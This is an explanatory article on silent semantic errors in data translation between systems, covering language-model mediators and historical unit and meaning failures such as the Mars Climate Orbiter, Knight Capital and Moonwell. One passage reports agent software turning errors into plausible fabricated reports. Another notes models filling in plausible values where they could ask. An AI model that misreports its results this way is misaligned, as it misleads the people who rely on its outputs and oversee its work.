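# Silent semantic translation errors when language models mediate between software systems

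## What a silent semantic error is and how a model comes to make one

A silent semantic error is a translation between two software systems that passes every check in place but differs in meaning from the source. The receiving system stores or acts on a wrong value, and no error message appears. Translation is common because systems that exchange data rarely share the same names, units and date formats. A mediator is a program or model that translates data or requests from one system to another. Programmers have long written mediators by hand, but language models now do part of this work by matching fields, converting values, writing conversion code and sending requests to other programs.

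### The parts of an exchange

Much of this data travels as JSON, a text format that pairs each value with a field name. A schema specifies, in machine-readable form, which fields a record or request has and the type of each, such as text or number. Schema validation automatically checks whether a record fits its schema. *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2022) defines the usual vocabulary for this check. A schema can require a field, fix its type, set a minimum and maximum, or list the only values allowed. The type "integer" accepts any number without a fractional part, regardless of what it counts. Wright, Andrews and Hutton call these checks structural validation and warn that it "alone may be insufficient" for an application to use certain values correctly.

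An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. On the web, these requests travel over HTTP, the protocol that browsers use, and each reply carries a three-digit status code, such as 200 for success. *2xx Successful* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) defines all the success codes as meaning that the server "successfully received, understood, and accepted" the request. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9110* also provides the code 422 for content that is well formed but semantically erroneous, but a server can send it only for a mistake that its own software detects.

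A language model by itself produces text. To let it act on other software, developers surround it with a harness, the code that controls the model's input and runs its tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to an outside program, with the tool's name and named arguments. The harness returns the result of each call to the model, which may then make another. A model working in this loop is called an agent.

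The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to tools. Under the rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server publishes a list of its tools, each with a plain-language description, a schema for the arguments and, optionally, a schema for the result. A result can carry an error flag, which servers set for failures they notice, such as a date in the wrong format. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol project (2026) counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported a fourfold rise within the year.

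### A weather record, right and wrong

In *SAGAI-MID*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) built a mediator that uses language models to convert requests while a system is running. In their worked example, a weather service moves to a new version, but a client still sends a record for Amsterdam in the old format, with `temperature_celsius` at 18.5 and `timestamp` at 2026-06-23T14:30:00Z, where the final Z marks universal time (UTC). The new version takes `temp_f`, in Fahrenheit, and `recorded_at`, in seconds since the start of 1970. The correct values are 18.5 × 9/5 + 32 = 65.3 for `temp_f` and 1782225000 for `recorded_at`.

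Let x be the source record and t(x) its translation. Let S(x) be the meaning of x under the source system's conventions, and T(y) the meaning of a record y under the target system's conventions. The translation is correct if T(t(x)) = S(x). It is a silent semantic error if t(x) passes the checks but T(t(x)) ≠ S(x). In practice the equality needs some tolerance because conversions round values, as when the wind speed in the same record goes from 15.3 km/h to 9.51 mph. The equality also applies only to information the target can represent, so omitting a field that the new version lacks is not an error.

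Faults can arise at the level of format (the text does not parse), of structure (it parses, but a field is missing or has the wrong type) or of meaning. For the weather record they look like this, if the schema requires both fields, with `temp_f` as a number and `recorded_at` as an integer:

| Output for the new version | Fault | Level | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that breaks off before the closing bracket | Not valid JSON | Format | Parser rejects it |
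| `recorded_at`: "2026-06-23T14:30:00Z" | Text in place of an integer | Structure | Validation rejects it |
| No `temp_f` | Missing field | Structure | Validation rejects it |
| `temp_f`: 18.5 | Celsius figure in a Fahrenheit field | Meaning | Accepted |
| `recorded_at`: 1782217800 | Time two hours early | Meaning | Accepted |
| `temp_f`: 65.3 and `recorded_at`: 1782225000 | None | – | Accepted |

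A reader of the new system who finds 18.5 in `temp_f` would conclude that it was −7.5 °C in Amsterdam on a June afternoon. The mediator produces the time 1782217800 if it reads 14:30 as Amsterdam local time, which in summer is two hours, or 7,200 seconds, ahead of UTC. Both wrong values have the type that the schema declares. Checking that the temperature falls within a plausible range would not help much either, since 18.5 °F is an ordinary reading in January.

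The type leaves out the value's context, meaning the conventions needed to read it, such as unit, currency, scale, time zone or definition. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification has an example weather tool that returns a temperature, a humidity and a text on conditions. *Structured Output*, an MCP guide for Python programmers, has a weather tool with the same three field names and types, but it gives humidity as a fraction between 0 and 1, while the specification's example gives it as a percentage. A record from either tool passes validation against the other's schema, so a reading of 0.83, which means 83%, can be read as less than one per cent. The guide also shows a failure that is not silent, in which an upstream source stops sending humidity, validation fails and the client receives an error.

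### Counting silent errors

Whether an error is silent depends on the checks as well as on the translation. A mediator that only validates types would miss the Celsius figure in `temp_f`, but one that converts the result back to Celsius and compares it with the original would catch it. The silent error rate therefore needs to be reported separately from the overall error rate.

Suppose a mediator translates 1,000 weather records and gets 50 of them wrong. In 30 it leaves the timestamp as text, and validation rejects them. In the other 20 it copies the Celsius figure without converting it, and validation accepts them. The plain error rate is 5%, and the silent error rate, which is the share of all translations that are wrong but accepted, is 2%. The 30 rejected records take time to handle, but somebody knows about them. The silent error rate can mislead on its own, because a check that rejects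 everything brings it down to zero. It should be reported with the share of correct translations that the checks reject.

Published figures with similar names use other denominators. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) tested coding agents five times on each task. Its "silent semantic failure rate" is the share of failed runs that come from tasks where the agent submitted a solution all five times but never a correct one. The rate was 40% for the Claude model and 16% for the Gemini model. These percentages are shares of failed runs, not of all runs.

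### Three places where a model can stand

In direct conversion, the model rewrites each record into the target format. Larsen and Moghaddam split this into two steps. The model first maps the fields of one schema to those of the other, then applies that mapping to the record. Because a model's output can vary from one call to the next, an error in the second step may appear in one record but not in the next thousand. Their system can also store and reuse the mapping, in which case an error in the mapping affects every later record.

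A generated adapter is conversion code that the model writes once. In the same system, three steps (mapping, writing the code, and compiling it with a trial run on sample input) produce a Python function that then processes every record without calling a model again. If the function copies Celsius values into `temp_f`, it makes the same mistake on every record until somebody replaces it. Such an error can do more damage, but it is probably easier to spot, since a whole June may appear to be below freezing, and easier to repair, since the corrected code can run again on the stored originals.

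Even fixed code can give correct output on one machine and wrong output on another. The adapter that Larsen and Moghaddam print replaces the final Z of the timestamp with an explicit offset of zero hours. If the model had written code that merely deletes the Z, Python would interpret the time as local to the machine. On a server set to UTC the output would be correct, so a trial run there would not reveal the error. On a server set to Amsterdam time the same code would yield 1782217800, and in winter, when Amsterdam is one hour ahead of UTC, the error would shrink to 3,600 seconds. A stored adapter can also become wrong later, because the system files it under a fingerprint of the two schemas and keeps using it if a data provider changes a unit but not the schema.

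An agent that calls tools translates a person's request into arguments, then translates the results into an answer or into the arguments of the next call. Suppose someone asks for the hours last week above 65 degrees, meaning Fahrenheit, but the weather tool filters in Celsius. A call with a minimum of 65 is valid, so the server returns 200 with an empty list, and the agent reports that there were no such hours. The agent can also misread units in a result. One tool in MCP's Python guide returns a temperature as the text "17" and gives the unit only in the tool's description, so the agent has to connect the two. Each error affects one request, but it carries over into every later step that uses the result. If an unclear description caused the error, many agents may well make the same mistake.

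With agents, the loss can also occur on the server's side. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) defines a silent failure as a response with a success status whose content does not answer the request. In its example, an agent asks a catalog how many samples meet two conditions. The documentation gives the wrong name for one filter, so the server ignores that filter and returns a well-formed count of the samples that meet the other condition. The reply alone does not reveal the fault, because it is a valid answer to a different question. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SilentProbe* that an empty reply looks the same whether nothing matched or the server failed to interpret the query correctly.

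### The universal adapter and the worry about it

The main argument for letting models do this work is that it costs less. A hand-written converter serves one pair of systems in one direction, so twenty systems that all exchange data need up to 380 converters, and each may need changes when either system changes. Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that this expense prevents many useful connections. Large platforms also have a motive to stay closed, because users who cannot take their data and contacts elsewhere tend to stay.

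Marro and Torr argue that language models weaken both barriers. A model can infer which fields of two schemas correspond and write the code that connects them. Where a service has no API, an agent can operate the website as a person would. They call the result a "universal adapter", which could in principle connect any two digital services when needed. They expect it to especially help organisations with small technical budgets, such as non-profits and local administrations, and users who want to change providers. As evidence of progress, they cite WebArena, a test of agents on realistic websites, where the best score rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for humans.

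This evidence shows more about how many tasks agents can complete than about how accurately they translate data, because a success rate does not separate failures that stop with an error from those that look finished. Marro and Torr distinguish syntactic interoperability, an agreement on formats and protocols, from semantic interoperability, a consistent interpretation of the data. They list invented mappings and omitted fields among the risks, "leading to silent data corruption", but judge these to be engineering and governance problems that do not outweigh the benefits. However, if an engineer still has to confirm the meaning of every field, a converter that costs nothing to write saves only part of the original cost. Formal vocabularies that all parties agree on in advance would reduce the need for such checks, but they are slow to develop and require experts. Marro and Torr suggest using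 them where they exist and relying on models elsewhere.

The tolerance for unexpected input that makes models useful also lets them make silent errors. If a conventional program looks up `temperature_celsius` and the source renames the field to `temp`, the program typically halts with an error, and an engineer finds out that day. A model given the same record will usually put a plausible value into `temp_f`, and if `temp` was already in Fahrenheit, it may convert it again. The model could also stop and ask, but the task of filling in a target schema doesn't require it to.

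Other design choices also let silent errors through. Model providers offer an output mode that guarantees valid JSON of a declared shape, and Larsen and Moghaddam use it throughout. It prevents format errors and many structural errors, which are the loud ones, but doesn't check whether the values are correct. In their tests of six models, the field names were almost always right and most failures were in the values. Their mediator also has two safeguards, a vote among several model outputs and a set of fixed conversion rules, but these start only when validation fails. A Celsius figure in `temp_f` would therefore not trigger them unless the model had reported low confidence in the mapping. The fixed rules always produce some output, on the principle that in production "a failed transformation is worse than a best-effort one". That is reasonable for a weather display, but for a payment or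 a dose of medicine it seems safer to let the transformation fail.

Experience from one production system supports the concern. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) classified eight weeks of incidents in an agent system and found a kind of failure specific to software that writes prose, in which the software turns errors into plausible fabricated reports. Thousands of tests and hundreds of other automatic checks blocked 87% of the incidents from recurring but had prevented none of the new ones. The longest-lasting failures occurred in the connections between simple parts that each worked correctly. Engineers were causing failures of this last kind long before language models existed, and a hand-written program that copies 18.5 into `temp_f` without converting it fails just as silently.

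## Case histories of unit and meaning errors between systems

Some silent semantic errors caused such large losses that investigators reconstructed them step by step. Their findings show what the value meant on each side, why the checks missed the error, and who could have noticed it in time. Of the five cases here, only the last, at the lending service Moonwell, involved a language model.

### Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999: pound-seconds read as newton-seconds

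NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 and lost it on 23 September 1999 as it was braking into orbit. The Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* put the orbiter's cost at $125 million. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built and operated the spacecraft, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) navigated it. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to the contents of one file passed between the two organizations.

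The file described thruster firings. Sunlight pressing on the solar array slowly turned the spacecraft, and flywheels inside countered the rotation by spinning faster. Before the wheels reached their limit, small thrusters fired so the wheels could slow down, which the board calls a desaturation event. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path. A program on the ground processed the data from each event and wrote the impulse (force multiplied by time) into the file, which JPL's navigation software used to calculate the trajectory.

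A written interface specification required the impulse in newton-seconds, but the ground program wrote it in pound-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of the firings by a factor of 4.45. For example, a firing of 10 pound-seconds appears in the file as 10. Its true impulse is 44.5 newton-seconds, which changes the speed of a 629 kg spacecraft (the orbiter's mass at launch) by 44.5/629, or about 0.071 metres per second. Software that takes the 10 as newton-seconds calculates a change of 0.016 metres per second.

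No check detected the error, because 10 is a valid number in either unit. The specification stated the right unit, but it relied on people to follow it, and the developers of the ground program did not. The navigators assumed they had. The board found no sign that anyone had tested the ground program from end to end against the specification.

More obvious faults in the same file delayed the discovery. The navigators could not use the file for the first four months of the flight because it had format errors and wrong data on the spacecraft's orientation. They modelled the firings themselves, using e-mails in which the contractor told them when one was happening. Engineers had fixed the format by April 1999, and within a week the navigators could see that the file underestimated the firings.

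Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators did not find the cause of the trajectory errors. The Doppler shift of the radio signal shows only motion along the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. The errors also accumulated faster than anyone at JPL expected, because desaturation events came 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had assumed. The orbiter's solar array was asymmetrical, so sunlight turned it more than it had turned Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier spacecraft with symmetrical arrays. The navigators thought the two spacecraft were closely similar. Engineers had planned to flip the orbiter 180 degrees every day to cancel the effect of sunlight, but they later dropped the plan as unnecessary and did not tell the navigators.

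There was plenty of evidence. The spacecraft's own software calculated the velocity changes in metric units, correctly, and transmitted them to Earth, but the navigators learned this only long after launch. The board thought that an early comparison of these figures with the tracking data might have exposed the error. During the spring and summer, navigators noticed that the Doppler signal after a firing differed from what they expected, and they raised it by e-mail instead of filing a formal anomaly report. As the spacecraft approached Mars, they calculated its path from Doppler and distance measurements together, and then from each type alone. The Doppler-only solutions consistently put it closer to the planet, and the team never resolved the disagreement. Meanwhile the estimates of the closest approach kept falling:

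| Time of estimate | Closest approach to Mars |
|---|---|
| 8 September, plan for the last scheduled course correction | 226 km |
| In the week after that correction, made on 15 September | 150–170 km |
| About an hour before the engine started on 23 September | As low as 110 km |
| After the loss, with the impulse figures corrected | 57 km |

The team believed the orbiter could survive down to an altitude of 80 km. Shortly before arrival, staff discussed an extra course correction that could have raised its path, but nobody had completed the analysis, tests and procedures for it. Four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies. The unit error was discovered two days later.

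A prelaunch test that traced a thruster firing of known size through to the navigation software's output would have caught the error. A routine comparison with the spacecraft's own figures during the flight would probably have caught it too. A limit on plausible values would have been much less effective, because a small firing divided by 4.45 still looks like a small firing. Unit types in a programming language would have helped only if the file had included the unit with the number.

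A NASA official quoted in SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* said that "the problem here was not the error" but the failure of the agency's checks to detect it. The board named the unit error as the single root cause, alongside eight contributing causes, but it used a NASA definition of root cause as the first controllable failure in the chain. The board's recommendations for the next Mars mission fit the official's view, since they include auditing all data passed between the two organisations and comparing the main navigation method with others.

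### Knight Capital, 2012: a flag with two meanings

A value can also change its meaning when one program is updated and another is not. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes through its order router. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the events as part of a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

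The router split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent them to the exchanges. That morning the New York Stock Exchange was starting a new programme for retail investors, and Knight had written new code for it. To mark the orders that qualified, the programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no field, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left its code on the servers. The new code was supposed to replace the Power Peg code, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers.

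An order with the flag set to "yes" therefore had two meanings. Seven servers correctly processed it as an order for the retail programme, but the eighth started Power Peg. Power Peg had originally counted the shares already bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was full, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the router and did not retest the old code. Without the counter, the eighth server kept sending child orders after the parent order was full. The router turned 212 small retail orders into 4 million trades in 397 million shares.

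"Yes" was a permitted value of the flag on every server, so the message itself gave no grounds for rejection. Most of Knight's controls on erroneous orders checked them before they reached the router. A cap on order prices did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these had. It would not have helped anyway, because the error was in the quantity. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to any control that could stop trading. Its main monitoring program sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy.

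At about 8:01 that morning, well before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight began sending e-mails to a group of employees. The 97 messages mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Another part of the order system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it did not pass this on to the router.

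Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, presumably because it was the most recent change. Reverting to the previous version is often a sensible first step, but here it made things worse because incoming orders still used the flag's new meaning. The seven servers then also interpreted the flag in its old sense and started Power Peg.

The SEC thought that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the loss. A more general check, which the SEC also found missing, compares the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. If a customer orders q shares, the child orders together must not trade more than q. This check works whatever the flag means and whichever server is out of date, and it would have detected the error at the first overfilled order.

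Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using data from a weekend disaster test to generate prices on Monday morning. The test data were presumably in the usual format, and the mistake was to treat them as current. Knight tightened the controls on that one system, and the SEC criticised it for preventing only an exact repetition of the error. The penalty for the 2012 incident was $12 million (SEC, 2013), much less than that incident's trading loss.

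### Excel and gene names: text read as dates

Microsoft Excel has repeatedly corrupted gene symbols, and researchers have counted the errors. Biologists refer to genes by short symbols, such as SEPT1 and MARCH1. When someone opens a text file containing these two symbols, Excel converts them to the dates 1 September and 1 March. If the user saves the file, the dates replace the symbols. Excel stores a date as a count of days since the start of 1900, so changing the cell's format later can leave a bare number. A MARCH1 that became 1 March 2016 then appears as 42430.

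Excel converts entries without notifying the user, a spreadsheet cell accepts text, dates and numbers, and one damaged entry is hard to see among thousands of rows. *Reproducible Data Analysis With R in Laboratory Hematology* traces the behaviour to the program's original purpose and describes conversion rules that suit business and finance, where an entry like "Sept 1" is almost always a date. The feature saves most users some typing but damages the data of a minority who use different conventions.

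Whether Excel turns a gene name into a date can also depend on the computer's language settings, so the same file may change on one researcher's computer but not on another's. In *Gene name errors*, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) found that the gene AGO2 had become 2 August, probably because Excel was set to a language such as Italian or Spanish, in which August is *agosto*. They think a Dutch setting turned MEI1 into 1 May and a Finnish one turned TAMM41 into "Jan-41".

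Measurements of the problem count published papers that supply at least one list of genes as an Excel file:

| Survey | Material | Affected |
|---|---|---|
| *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* | 18 journals, 2005–2015 | 704 of 3,597 papers (19.6%) |
| Abeysooriya and colleagues | Open-access genomics papers, 2014–2020 | 3,436 of 11,117 papers (30.9%) |
| *Gene Updater* | Selected journals, June 2022 | 28 of 81 files (34.6%) |

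These figures do not show a rising trend. The middle survey covered many more journals, and its software also recognised the five-digit numbers, which made up about 16% of the errors in a subset of the files. Within that survey, the yearly share varied between 28% and 33% with no clear trend, even though the earlier count had received a lot of attention in 2016. The last figure counts files, not papers, and comes from a small sample. Prestigious journals did worse than others, with errors in 39 of 74 such papers in *Cell*. Abeysooriya and colleagues suspect the reason is that papers in these journals have more and longer gene lists, but did not test this.

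Many gene lists include a second identifier or a description of the gene in the next column, which can help recover a name that was converted to a date. Without one, some names cannot be recovered, because both MARC1 and MARCH1 can become "Mar-01". The correction tool that *Gene Updater* presents could not repair files that contained such entries and no other identifier. To find these errors, Abeysooriya and colleagues advise sorting the column, which takes only seconds and brings dates and numbers to the top.

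Remedies so far have involved renaming genes and changing Excel. The committee that names human genes changed SEPT1 to SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 to MARCHF1, but Abeysooriya and colleagues still found 1,544 gene names across 104 groups of organisms that Excel converts to dates. Microsoft made a setting to switch off such conversions broadly available in October 2023, according to MyBroadband's *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess-up* (2023), but users have to know about the problem to look for the setting. Some scientists argue that these errors rarely affect a paper's conclusions. Abeysooriya and colleagues reply that the errors are a visible sign of a wider problem, since errors that do not look like dates are much harder to find.

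### Bithumb, 2026: won booked as bitcoin

On 6 February 2026 the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb credited customers with 620,000 bitcoin instead of 620,000 won. A person had entered the correct number but the wrong currency, so checking the amount's format would not have caught the error. Accounts differ on how many customers received the credit.

The size of the payment alone was evidence of a mistake, because 620,000 bitcoin is almost 3% of the 21 million that can ever exist. The exchange also knew its own holdings, a more useful figure, but did not compare the credit with them before booking it. That comparison would have stopped the payment without any information about what the employee had meant to enter.

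### Moonwell, 2026: a ratio used as a price

Nine days later, a similar error occurred in the code of Moonwell, a lending service that runs as a set of programs on public blockchains. Users deposit one cryptocurrency as collateral and borrow another, and a component called an oracle supplies the prices. If the collateral's value falls too low, anyone may repay part of the loan and take collateral in return. Automated trading programs watch for such opportunities and act within seconds.

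One of the currencies, cbETH, represents ether (ETH) that its owners have deposited to earn rewards, and one cbETH buys about 1.12 ETH. Its dollar price is the product of two numbers:

cbETH in dollars = (ETH per cbETH) × (dollars per ETH)

Multiplying the ratio of 1.12 by ether's price of about $1,960 gives roughly $2,200. On 15 February 2026, Moonwell switched to a new oracle configuration that supplied only the ratio, and the lending program took 1.12 as a price in dollars. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* quotes Moonwell's post-mortem, which gives the missing multiplication as the cause.

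Trading programs could now repay about a dollar of debt and receive a cbETH worth $2,200, and they took 1,096 cbETH. According to Rekt's anonymously written *Moonwell*, a smaller number of users deposited a little collateral and borrowed cbETH at the false price. Moonwell was left with $1.78 million in loans that nobody would repay. About 181 of the borrowers who lost their collateral had separate net losses totaling $2.68 million, according to a summary of the recovery plan on the website of the exchange MEXC.

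The change had passed an automated review by GitHub's Copilot, a human review and a vote with 99.1% in favour. The tests included a check that the price was above zero, which 1.12 passed. Moonwell's risk manager noticed the discrepancy within four minutes and cut the borrowing limit almost to nothing. Seizures of collateral continued, however, because correcting the oracle required a vote and a waiting period of five days that nobody could bypass.

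The market price of cbETH was public, and Moonwell had reason to check it. In November 2025, an oracle had reported a price of about 1.65 million ETH for another token, wrsETH, which led to $3.7 million in bad debt. A test that compares each new price with the last one and stops the launch if they differ by more than, for example, half would have caught an error of this size.

The AI's role in the error is less clear than the headlines suggested. A Moonwell developer submitted the change, and its record names Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. On that basis, OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an AI-generated summary, lists the case as an AI incident. Rekt also writes that the AI made the error, but its list of Claude's contributions includes items such as the test for a price above zero and not the faulty price feed. In that list,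 Rekt faults Claude for failing to flag the feed but does not establish who wrote the wrong line.

The security auditor who first blamed Claude later softened his criticism. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that he conceded even senior developers could have made the same mistake, and criticised the project's testing instead. Mikko Ohtamaa of Trading Strategy similarly said, in remarks quoted by Protos, that automated tests catch such errors whoever writes the code, and that here "there was no test case for price sanity". Patrick Collins of the security firm Cyfrin focused more on the tool. Rekt quotes his warning that "AI is really good at convincing you that your code is good".

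The missing test explains why the error reached customers, and the neat code may explain why several reviewers saw no need for the test. If Claude wrote the line, this is a case of a faulty generated adapter.

### What the cases have in common

Comparison with a second figure from another source would have exposed each error. Such a figure existed in every case except some of the gene lists: the spacecraft's own calculations, the size of the customer's order, the exchange's holdings, the market price. Nobody had arranged for a program to compare the two. Better documentation alone would probably not have been enough, since the orbiter's specification already stated the correct unit.

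A cruder comparison can catch a larger error. Moonwell's price was wrong by a factor of almost 2,000, so even a very loose limit would have caught it. The orbiter's error was a factor of 4.45 on small quantities, and finding it took an independent calculation of the same thruster firing. The gene-name errors have no numerical size, so the useful check is whether each entry is a gene symbol.

Noticing the problem was also not enough to stop it. People at Moonwell noticed within minutes, but the rules prevented them from fixing it. Knight's senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened but had no procedure for disconnecting the router. The orbiter's navigators had successively lower estimates but no course correction ready.

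These cases are well known because of the damage they did, and investigators who start from a known failure can easily pick out the relevant warning. The SEC's order does not include the number of harmless messages received by the same Knight employees who received the 97 e-mails that now look unmistakable. The cases also cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody counted the thruster files, software installations and price feeds that kept their meaning. Only the gene-name surveys have a denominator, and they count a paper as affected if even one symbol in it has changed, so the share of damaged symbols is probably far below 30.9%.

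## Why a schema does not settle what the data mean

Two systems can use the same field names, types and formats, yet the same value can mean different things in each. Database researchers call this semantic heterogeneity and have worked on merging separately designed schemas since the early 1980s. Madnick, in *From VLDB to VMLDB (Very MANY Large Data Bases)*, traces the problem to context, which he describes as a collection of implicit assumptions. A schema contains only the assumptions its designers wrote down.

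Conventions that a schema leaves unwritten can affect much of the data. Firat, Madnick and Grosof (2002), in *Knowledge Integration to Overcome Ontological Heterogeneity*, compared accounting figures for the same companies in two commercial databases, Worldscope and Disclosure. They report variations of 4% for total assets, 20% for net sales, 40% for the number of employees and 92% for five-year earnings growth. These percentages are presumably the share of companies whose figures differed. After talking to the vendor's representatives, they attributed the differences to the databases' different definitions and formats.

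### Seven kinds of mismatch

Researchers have classified such differences in several ways. Firat's *Information Integration Using Contextual Knowledge and Ontology Merging* (2003) notes that one earlier scheme treats a difference in units as a conflict between schemas, and another as a conflict between data. Someone building a mediator will find it more useful to sort mismatches by what a correct conversion needs. Further examples appear in Doan and Halevy's *Semantic Integration Research in the Database Community* (2004), Sciore, Siegel and Rosenthal's *Using Semantic Values to Facilitate Interoperability Among Heterogeneous Information Systems*, and a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare.

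| Kind | Example | What a conversion needs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | `area` is a house's location in one database and its floor space in another | The right pairing of fields | Doan and Halevy |
| Unit and scale | Daimler-Benz's sales are 97,737,000,000 (marks) in one database and 56,268,168 (thousands of dollars) in another | A factor, or an exchange rate for the right date | MIT OpenCourseWare |
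| Code list | The letter A is 65 in the ASCII character code and 193 in the EBCDIC code | A lookup table | Sciore and colleagues |
| Granularity | One database places a company in Paris, another in France | A table of cities and countries, which works in one direction only | Sciore and colleagues |
| Time reference | The "latest" share price is current in one source and 20 minutes old in another | A second price, from the right moment | Firat |
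| Identity of the entity | DAIMLER-BENZ, DAIMLER-BENZ AG and DAIMLER BENZ CORP are one company | A list of names that belong together | MIT OpenCourseWare |
| Definition | Exxon's revenue includes excise taxes in one database and excludes them in another | The amount of tax | Firat and colleagues |

Schema validation catches a few of these errors by luck, for example when one system's `area` field holds text and the other's holds a number, but most of them pass.

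Differences in definition are especially hard to convert, because no factor or lookup table turns gross revenue into net. The mediator needs another figure, and the formula can change. For Exxon before 1996, Firat and colleagues found that Worldscope's revenue equalled Disclosure's net sales minus excise taxes. After 1996, the formula also subtracted earnings from equity interests and other revenue. A converter that was right in 1995 would have been wrong two years later, even if neither schema had changed.

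A schema can make a convention explicit in a field name, as `temperature_celsius` does for one unit. Firat thinks it may be neither possible nor desirable for every term to specify currency, scale, tax treatment and everything else in this way. With 30 currencies, three scales and two tax treatments, a price alone would need 180 terms. Sciore and colleagues make the same objection to data types with names like "thousandYen".

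### Values that carry their context

In their 1994 paper, Sciore and colleagues proposed that systems exchange semantic values instead of bare numbers. A semantic value is a simple value together with its context, which they write as a set of properties:

3 (Currency = 'Yen', ScaleFactor = 1000)

This denotes 3,000 yen. Each property has a conversion function that takes a value, its present convention and the desired one. Suppose the 3 is a price and the receiving system expects single dollars. At 0.0096 dollars to the yen, the conversion takes two steps:

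1. Scale: 3 × 1,000 = 3,000 yen
2. Currency: 3,000 × 0.0096 = 28.80 dollars

A program that reads the bare 3 as dollars gets a price 9.6 times too low. Ignoring the scale makes the price 1,000 times too small, but ignoring the currency makes it about 104 times too large. Because the two mistakes partly cancel, the price is much more plausible than it would be with either mistake alone.

Sciore and colleagues also classify conversion functions. A function is total if it works for every input. The function that converts between cities and countries is not total, since nobody can derive "Paris" from "France". A function is lossless if converting through intermediate steps gives the same result as converting directly, so that a value converted there and back is unchanged. Conversion between feet and inches is lossless, but currency conversion may not be. If a table lists 0.0096 dollars to the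 yen and 104 yen to the dollar, 3,000 yen converts to $28.80, which converts back to 2,995.20 yen. A check that converts a result back and compares it with the original must allow for such differences.

Each system has a description of its conventions. A context mediator compares the two descriptions, then finds and applies the conversion functions it needs. If the receiver requires a price to be identified as the latest trade or the latest close, and the source's description does not specify which it is, the mediator cannot convert the price and the request fails. A language model would usually fill in a plausible value instead.

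Researchers at MIT developed the idea into a system called Context Interchange. *Context Interchange* (Goh, Bressan and colleagues, 1997) works through a query that asks which companies earned more than they spent. One database lists revenue in each company's local currency, with yen amounts in thousands. Another lists expenses in units of one dollar. For the Japanese company NTT, the first database lists revenue as 1,000,000 and the second lists expenses as 5,000,000.

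Without mediation, the query compares 1,000,000 with 5,000,000 and returns an empty list. With it, the query goes through these steps:

1. The mediator finds from the context descriptions that the currency depends on the company's country, and the scale on the currency.
2. It splits the query into three cases. Dollar revenues need no conversion, yen revenues need a factor of 1,000 and an exchange rate, and all others need only an exchange rate.
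3. It adds the tables that supply the countries' currencies and the exchange rates.
4. The database software runs the new query and calculates NTT's revenue as 1,000,000 × 1,000 × 0.0096 = 9,600,000 dollars, which exceeds the expenses. NTT appears in the answer.

Users can also ask about the conventions themselves, for example where the two databases use different scales. The mediator answers that the scales differ by a factor of 1,000 for companies that report in yen.

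With this design, twenty systems need only twenty context descriptions and a shared library of conversion functions, instead of up to 380 converters. However, somebody has to know each system's conventions and describe them correctly. If the description of the first database left out the exception for yen, the mediator would calculate a revenue of $9,600 and drop NTT from the answer again.

### Matching fields and writing the conversion rule

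Doan and Halevy distinguish a match, which pairs fields that correspond, from a mapping, which specifies how to produce one from the other. In their example, two estate agencies merge and must move house listings from one database to the other. The field `price` in the first matches `list-price` in the second, but the mapping also uses the fee rate of the agent who handles the house:

list-price = price × (1 + fee-rate)

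A house in Atlanta has a price of 360,000, and its agent charges 3%, so the correct list price is 370,800. A program that finds the right match but copies the number unchanged writes 360,000, which is a valid price but 10,800 too low.

The second task also has many more possible answers. The number of one-to-one matches to consider is at most the number of fields in one schema times the number in the other, whereas the number of formulas that could combine fields is unlimited. A model that matched every field correctly could still get the values wrong.

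Researchers write mappings as logical rules. Lenzerini (2002), in *Data Integration*, describes an integration system as a set of sources, a global schema that gives a unified view of them, and a mapping between the two. The two basic ways to write the mapping are global-as-view, which defines each part of the global schema by a query over the sources, and local-as-view, which describes each source by a query over the global schema.

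Firat and colleagues illustrate the difference with company profits. The global schema has profit after tax, but the source Quicken has profit before tax. Let c be a company, b its profit before tax, t its tax and p its profit after tax. As implications, the two rules are:

- Global-as-view: quicken(c, b) and yahoo(c, t) → profit(c, b − t)
- Local-as-view: quicken(c, b) → there are p and t such that profit(c, p), tax(c, t) and b = p + t

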